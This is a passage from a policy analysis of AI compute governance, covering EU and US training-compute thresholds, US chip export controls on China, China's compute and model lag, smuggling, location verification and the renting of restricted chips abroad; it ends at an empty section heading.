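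The threshold can also miss models close to the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by a Chinese company in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. On these figures, R1 used 40% of the EU's limit for lighter duties, and o1 used four times that limit. Neither model would reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

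The o1 figure is weak. Epoch AI calls it a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. R1 falls below the EU threshold whatever the true figure for o1, unless R1's own estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5. The two models were not equal at everything, but R1 was close enough to the leading reasoning model that a rule meant for the most advanced models should at least have prompted someone to look at it.

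R1's public weights widen the gap. The EU exempts developers who publish a model under a free licence from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A model like R1 could therefore carry fewer duties than o1, even though R1's developer, unlike o1's, can no longer control who uses the model.

Even within a single company, the model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. OpenAI had shifted effort to post-training, where additional compute was producing larger gains. Any legal threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

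Developers can also start from a model someone else has trained. If they train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), the Commission does not count the compute that went into the stronger model. Those who modify an existing model directly normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that fine-tune models, but it has odd results for large modifications. If the original model used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ without becoming responsible for the result, although a new model trained with that much compute would be at twice the 10²⁵ threshold. If the original used 9 × 10²⁴ and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold, yet on the Commission's reading neither company seems to have a duty to notify. The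 Commission says that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark and that it may change its approach.

None of these totals includes inference compute, so gains from longer reasoning stay outside the legal count.

### Is compute a measure of risk or a filter?

The best-known case against fixed thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, because developers have better data and better ways to tune a model after pre-training. Scaling laws don't remove the uncertainty, since they predict a model's average error and not which abilities it will have. Hooker therefore sees no good evidence that risk changes at 10²⁵ or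 10²⁶ FLOP, and concludes that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept the critics' premises. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold only as a first filter, as do Heim and Koessler. Compute is a practical measure for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, an official can in principle verify it afterwards, and a threshold excludes most universities and small companies without anyone having to test their models.

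The two sides also disagree about sudden jumps in ability. Some researchers think the jumps are an artefact of scoring, because steady improvement looks like a leap when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. But according to the article, all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If developers cannot foresee which abilities a larger model will have, that is a reason to examine the largest models early, whether or not risk changes at a particular compute threshold.

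This reply works better when the filter catches too many models than when it misses some. Catching too many wastes some effort, but a closer look can correct the mistake. Nobody has a reason to look closely at a model the filter missed. Compute is therefore a reasonable filter for abilities that first appear in the largest training runs, but a poor one for abilities that smaller developers are reproducing.

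*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. A threshold would still cover the few companies at the frontier, but it would miss a rapidly growing number of others that had reached the same capabilities.

### Amending the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The clause lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons but sets no schedule or formula. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, is among the experts who support a revision, according to Bertuzzi's 2025 article.

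The Commission has moved slowly on the threshold. It put a review on its priority list for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on press reports of an internal note. By April it had not committed to a change, and the July text kept the original number.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt many models that are no longer near the frontier from the heavier duties. This relief would be temporary, because if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they outgrow a tenfold increase in about 20 months. Raising the threshold would also widen the gap below it. If Epoch AI's guess is right, o1 would have fallen outside the heavier duties along with R1.

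Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover R1, but also many models that nobody considers advanced. No single threshold can include every capable model and exclude every unremarkable one, because the two groups overlap in the compute they use.

### Exceptions in both directions

The EU lets developers and officials correct the threshold's classification of models case by case. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can use actual or forecast test results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot succeed by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still needs them.

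This procedure could excuse many of the models that cross the threshold as budgets grow, and the case for excusing them gets stronger as the frontier moves further ahead of them. But a small staff of officials has to examine each argument, so some of the burden lifted from developers falls on that staff. An excused developer must also notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

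The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that typically underlie AI agents.

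Designation is the EU's most direct way to regulate a model like R1, since it does not depend on training compute. But officials need evidence about a model before they can designate it, and they usually get that evidence after release. The heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If the weights are already public by then, the developer can still assess risks and report incidents, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

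It also makes the rules less predictable, because a developer can no longer tell from its own FLOP count whether the heavier duties will apply. Clearer criteria would help, but in its 2026 list the Commission put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside.

### Thresholds relative to the leading models

A regulator could tie the threshold to the frontier, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Hooker favours a moving threshold of this general kind. Such a threshold would keep the number of covered models from rising steadily as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the one-tenth version would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

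Such a rule needs trustworthy figures for the largest runs, which companies often keep secret. A developer might not know before training whether its model would be covered, because that could depend on a competitor's unannounced run. A single wasteful run can also raise the threshold too far. If a company uses 10²⁷ FLOP to train a mediocre model, the threshold rises to 10²⁶, and a rival's better model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls below it.

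By design, a relative threshold also stops covering older levels of capability as the leading models advance, even if those levels are dangerous. Neither the EU nor the American states set their main compute threshold this way, although the EU's underlying definition of systemic risk is already relative to the most advanced models.

### Revenue and spending

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a $500 million threshold for the developer's revenue. The revenue threshold puts the heavier duties on companies that can afford a safety team and spares a small company that happens to train one large model. Officials can also check revenue much more easily than FLOP.

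A company can build a very capable model before it earns any revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no customers could train above 10²⁶ FLOP and avoid California's duty to publish a safety framework. Adding revenue as a second condition also doesn't extend the law to models like R1, because a developer below the compute threshold is exempt however much it earns.

Some lawmakers have included the cost of the training run in their thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of roughly $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same sum buys about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years later. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold therefore corresponds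 to more compute without new legislation, which limits the number of models covered but leaves larger runs uncovered.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had the same two conditions, except that a model distilled from a covered one would also be covered if its own compute cost more than $5 million. That would have closed part of the gap left by the EU's counting rules, provided officials could establish which model a developer had distilled.

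A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would be harder to avoid by training efficiently, because it would cover all of the company's models once its spending was high enough. It would still miss a small company that cheaply reproduces a leading company's results.

### Testing capability directly

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. They can identify capable models that were trained efficiently with little compute, and clear weaker models that used a lot of compute inefficiently. If testers give a model tools and time to reason, they can also measure some of the capability gains that aren't reflected in training FLOP.

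Under the AI Act, a model can already be classified as having systemic risk because tests show that it matches the most advanced models, and the Commission can add benchmarks to the law. Until it does, a developer whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has no official test score for judging when the heavier duties begin, so in practice classification depends mostly on the presumption based on compute.

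Capability tests impose a burden that compute thresholds avoid, because every developer would need to run them to learn whether it was covered, including the many whose models are plainly harmless. The results depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they supply, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties has little reason to try hard. Scores can also be inflated if test questions appear in the training data. Testing also has to wait until the model exists.

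Forecasts help somewhat with the timing. The Commission already accepts predicted benchmark results from developers who contest their classification, but forecasts are least reliable for abilities that appear abruptly.

The UK relies on testing and sets no threshold, so the government has none to keep up to date. Its AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers, but Ansari notes that this arrangement lasts only as long as developers choose to take part.

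## US limits on chip exports to China

US export controls limit AI in China by restricting access to chips. American law does not stop a Chinese company from training a model of any size, but Nvidia and its American competitors need a licence to sell that company their fastest chips. Better algorithms do not exempt a company from these controls, as they can from a training-compute threshold, but they reduce the disadvantage of having fewer fast chips.

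### How the rules measure a chip

The rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Many chips work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same TPP at either length. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

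| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 5,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | about 148 | 16 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |

### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for any chip sold to China that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 narrowly met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed the chip's connections to other chips without reducing its computing speed, and sold this version in China as the A800. It did the same with the much faster H100, which became the H800.

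The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about connections, so that arithmetic speed alone could bring a chip under the rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US began to require a licence for them too. Their combined arithmetic speed was equal to that of about 224,000 H100s.

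That conversion understates the H20's capabilities. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and the H20 has very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. A rule based on TPP therefore restricts training more tightly than inference, and developers have relied more on inference since 2022.

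The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the most powerful chip ever approved for China. Trump said 25% of the proceeds would go to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

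A January 2026 rule set out how officials would decide on export licences case by case. It required sellers to certify that exports would not reduce supply to American customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year.

Very little of this reached China at first. In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Beijing had told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. It later ordered customs officers to intercept the H200 and a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post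 Washington export controls*). By its latest earnings call, in November, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

The effect of a fixed TPP limit changes over time in a different way from that of a fixed training FLOP limit. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 was nearly as fast as an A100 in 2022 but is less than a tenth as fast as a B300 today. As long as the US keeps the limit unchanged, the best chip that China can freely import falls further behind the best chip sold elsewhere. A buyer can still make up the difference by using more of the slower chips, but this takes more money, electricity and engineering.

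### What the controls were for

The controls have mainly aimed to keep American technology from strengthening China's military and to keep American models ahead, as Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, supports both aims but wants the government to rely less on export controls.

The controls are weak at their military aim, which requires denying China chips altogether, because many military uses need few chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, lists Chinese procurement documents that name restricted chips. A state institute awarded a contract for a system with four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. These documents don't prove that the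 buyers received the chips or that the military would use them. But a buyer who needs four chips can probably find them, even though China is short of hundreds of thousands.

Keeping American models ahead requires only a relative effect, which the controls can achieve even if some chips get through.

### How much less compute China has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch AI worked this out from customs records and included the chips that China makes itself. This is the closest published estimate to the widely repeated figure that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, uses the 16-fold figure but does not name the estimate behind it.

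The two figures may refer to different dates or count different things, such as chips located in the US and chips that American companies own anywhere. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates support the lower figure. They imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide, or 9%. (An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100.)

The gap in production is wider. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 50 to 1, again without naming an estimate. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times the 880,000 it expects from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. This comparison leaves out other AI chip companies in both countries.

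One possible explanation for the figure of 50 is that it leaves out Huawei chips that contain foreign memory. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that about 990,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese memory of some kind, and each has about half the speed of an H100. Together they amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or one forty-sixth of Nvidia's output. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether a chip with Korean memory counts as Chinese production.

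Chinese developers also have less compute in any one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

### How far Chinese models trail

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

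Individual scores are too imprecise to track the lag from month to month. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November, so the American frontier rose by about one point a month. The confidence interval around a single score often extends three points either way, and an error of that size would change a model's estimated lag by about three months.

Estimates from 2026 are similar. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it estimated in its paper that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap might be growing towards nine months, as it became harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and to train on the outputs of American models. The article relies partly on an index whose methods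 had just changed, so the widening is not yet well established.

Is seven months more or less than the shortage of compute would predict? Suppose the largest training runs in both countries grow fourfold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 12 a year. If Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the compute, they trail by

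ln(16) / ln(12) = 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

80,000 Hours also cites researchers' estimate that compute alone would produce a 13-month lag, and attributes much of the difference between that and the shorter observed lag to training on American models' outputs. But the predicted lag is sensitive to its inputs. It falls to nine months with Epoch AI's ratio of 7 to 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, it falls to nine months at 16 to 1 and six months at 7 to 1. The observed lag is consistent with some of these values, so it doesn't by itself show that Chinese developers have another way to catch up.

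The calculation also uses a country's total compute as a guide to the size of its largest training runs. In this case, the gap in total compute is reasonably close to the gap in largest training runs. Epoch AI's table lists several leading Chinese models of 2025 at between 3.4 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 14 to 19 times as much.

The controls probably didn't cause all of the lag, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, Chan notes, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. When DeepSeek released V4, it also admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers (McGuire, CFR, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China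 AI Rivalry*), a shortage that benchmark scores don't measure.

### Graphics cards under the limit

Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits, which the US deliberately set at that level. Republican congressman Brian Mast, who wrote a bill to tighten the controls, said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for Xbox games.

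A card with a TPP just below 4,800 has at most 30% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so a million of them equal at most about 300,000 H100s. That would be about a third of what Huawei will make this year and over 1% of what Nvidia will make. The cards are less useful for training than this comparison suggests, because they have less memory than data-centre chips and exchange data more slowly. They are better suited to running models small enough to fit on one or a few cards.

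This trade is legal under American rules and comes from ordinary progress in gaming hardware. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. China's order to stop the RTX 5090D V2 at the border suggests that its government also sees such cards as competition for Chinese chips.

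### Chinese chips and the memory shortage

Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese chips had 41%, and Huawei sold about half of those, according to an industry count that Chan cites. Market share doesn't measure how much compute China has gained, because the Chinese share also rises when American chips leave the market, whether or not Chinese companies make enough to replace them.

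High-bandwidth memory holds back production most. A leading AI chip has stacks of this memory next to its processor, because ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough. The US banned its sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates what Huawei's 1.5 million chips of 2026 will use instead:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
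| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. Many of the processors in Huawei's earlier chips were also foreign. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to get about 2 million of them from TSMC. Part of the growth in Chinese production has thus come from stockpiled foreign parts and evasion of export controls, and Huawei cannot count on either to continue.

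How far Huawei can catch up with Nvidia depends on how fast Chinese memory makers expand. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from threefold to ninefold. Multiplying 11 by nine gives a combined advantage of about 100-fold, so if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, Epoch AI expects it to reach only about 11%.

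China's processors are also limited because it cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 224 million. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI chip of that kind should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

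Huawei's chips compare least favourably on raw speed. If the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so a buyer might lose little by choosing Huawei for some inference work. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. However, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

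Chinese planners are more optimistic. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that a network of more than 2,000 companies is working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that this might be achievable for older chips but is not credible for the advanced ones that AI needs. Grunewald and Akula (2026) argue in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that significant gaps in the memory controls are also helping China catch up.

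### Doing more with fewer chips

A shortage of chips gives developers a stronger reason to save compute. Chan describes several methods that Chinese laboratories rely on heavily. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a small part of the model processes each token. Sparse attention compares each word with a selection of earlier words instead of all of them. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, sometimes only 4. American laboratories also use such methods, but Chan says they have become more central to research in China out of necessity.

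How far this can offset the controls depends on whether the methods work without large amounts of compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large training runs but does little for small ones or even harms them. They measure each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an older method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs.

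One analysis of published results estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times from the transformer, 7 to 11 times from mixture of experts, and about 5 to 7 times from sparse attention. It classes all three as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent advances are smaller. Rotary position embeddings, which tell the model where each word stands in a text, gave a gain of 1.7 times, and layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale, gave about the same. FlashAttention saves no FLOP, but it reduces the time spent waiting for memory, so attention, the step that compares words with one another, runs two to four times as fast.

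Sanderson and colleagues then trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Values above 1 mean a method saved compute.

| Method | Predicted kind | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
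| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as predicted, but never saved compute. The compute-independent methods did save compute, but their combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, which fits poorly with the idea that they help equally at every scale. Both models were tiny by current standards, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training long before the models had finished learning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about training at the scale at which DeepSeek or OpenAI works.

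Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it. This seems right about absolute progress, but methods that work at any scale help American developers just as much. Many Chinese laboratories publish their methods, so American ones can adopt them more easily. McGuire reads DeepSeek V4 as evidence that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with efficiency gains that American laboratories are also making.

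Compute-dependent methods would favour the US if the controls kept Chinese developers below the scale at which such methods become worthwhile. So far the controls have not done that. Sanderson and colleagues place the main benefits of a mixture of experts above 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek used about 30 times that to train V3. Training took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which Nvidia had slowed to fit the 2022 rule. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s and performed no better. The elevenfold difference exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, since the Llama model was unusually inefficient for its time, but it shows that a Chinese company could use the most valuable methods.

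### Smuggling

Smuggling breaks the export rules, so better enforcement can reduce it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on indictments and reports of chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and the other based on the number and size of dealers in China's grey market.

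China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Malaysia began to require export permits after the US threatened to restrict chip shipments there. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. This drop is the clearest sign that enforcement works, although some of the trade may have moved to other countries or gone unrecorded. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) still found active routes through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

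A bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Checking where the chips are

An exporter usually doesn't know where a chip is after selling it. Location verification would let the seller or the government check that the chip is still in the country it was sold for use in. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, or ping, and times its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If a chip stops replying, that is a reason to send an inspector.

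The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking, which as drafted could be data centre inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength, because a smuggler can sign a false statement more easily than it can make a ping's signal arrive early. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 does not require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets them count existing security practices towards compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

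The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm this.

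James Sanders, a researcher at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that location verification could cut smuggling to negligible levels. It would do less about the other routes. A chip that Chinese engineers rent in Malaysia would pass the check because it is where its owner says it is. Gaming cards under the limit are legal to ship, and a rule for new exports would not recover the chips already in China.

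By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. If the memory and manufacturing estimates are right, the equipment rules could matter most in the long run, because they limit how quickly China can replace the chips it cannot buy.

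### Did the controls create their own substitutes?

Chan argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, and a 2014 plan aimed for leadership by 2030. But Chan argues that the US restrictions under Trump and Biden made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. In Chan's account, they also pushed Chinese AI developers to work with Huawei, giving the company the demanding customers it had lacked when everyone could buy from Nvidia.

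McGuire and 80,000 Hours put more weight on what China still cannot make. They argue that the controls have worked where the US and its allies enforced them, above all on lithography machines, and that China's progress has depended on American chips and models obtained through the remaining gaps in the controls. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. McGuire thinks that closing the gaps could lengthen the American lead from months to years.

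The two accounts agree that, for now, China's chip industry is growing under protection but is still far too small to replace what the controls keep out, and production figures support this. They disagree about the 2030s, for which there are only forecasts. If Huawei's stacked chips and China's memory factories are ready on schedule, the controls will have held China back for several years but also helped to create a competitor. Rasser accepts that a self-sufficient China would be harder to predict, but doubts that the US could ever have kept it dependent.

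When Nvidia hoped to sell China another chip, the B30A, IFP argued that selling China more chips would not slow its own chip industry. It said that Huawei already could not make enough chips to meet demand, so American sales would take few of its customers, and that Beijing could guarantee Huawei a market by restricting imports. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits that argument. The refusal also means that part of China's chip shortage since January 2026 has been the Chinese government's own choice, so the later lag in Chinese models is a poorer measure of what the American controls achieve.

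## Renting restricted chips in other countries

The US rules on chip sales depend on where a chip goes and who receives it. When a company in Beijing rents a thousand Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and the operator still owns them. The company sends its data and programs over the internet and downloads the trained model. For training, this is nearly as good as having the chips in China. As data centres spread through Southeast Asia, controls on shipments therefore became less effective, even where nobody smuggled chips.

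### How renting came to look lawful

Long before it controlled AI chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export rules, advised that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It gave this advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

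In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sold anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS guidance in May 2026 confirmed that this covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy an H100 without a licence. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them abroad. Demand fell in China and rose among its neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

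BIS now holds that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. It advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some of the earlier renting was evasion rather than leakage.

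Limiting Chinese companies to about half of a data centre's business restricts little if the data centre is large. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, Nvidia told operators in early November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 20,000 H100s could have complied and still rented 9,800 of them to Chinese developers.

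### How much compute Chinese companies rent

BIS did not say how much renting takes place when it announced new restrictions in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The renting does not appear in Chinese customs records either, because the chips never enter China.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the US and 10% is in China, which leaves 18% in the rest of the world as a rough upper bound on what Chinese companies could rent there. If they rented a quarter of that, they would have the use of 14.5% of the total, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from about 7:1 to 5:1. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, China's lag, as predicted from this ratio, would shrink from about nine months to just under eight. The quarter is only an illustration, but even renting the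 whole 18% would leave Chinese developers with less than half as much compute as there is in the US.

Some companies depend on renting much more than these totals suggest. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba are the developers that rely more heavily on overseas data centres. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

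Moonshot also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That sum would rent about 9,500 H100s for a year, or 3,200 for three years, at the rather low price of $1.80 an hour per chip that Heim and Koessler assumed.

In July 2026 the White House made an unproven accusation about the chips behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. That month Moonshot responded to a different charge, that K3 owed its performance to distillation, by telling China's National Business Daily that the performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't establish which chips Moonshot used or where they were. If it rented American chips abroad, it may not have broken the rules as operators then understood them.

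### The November 2026 rule

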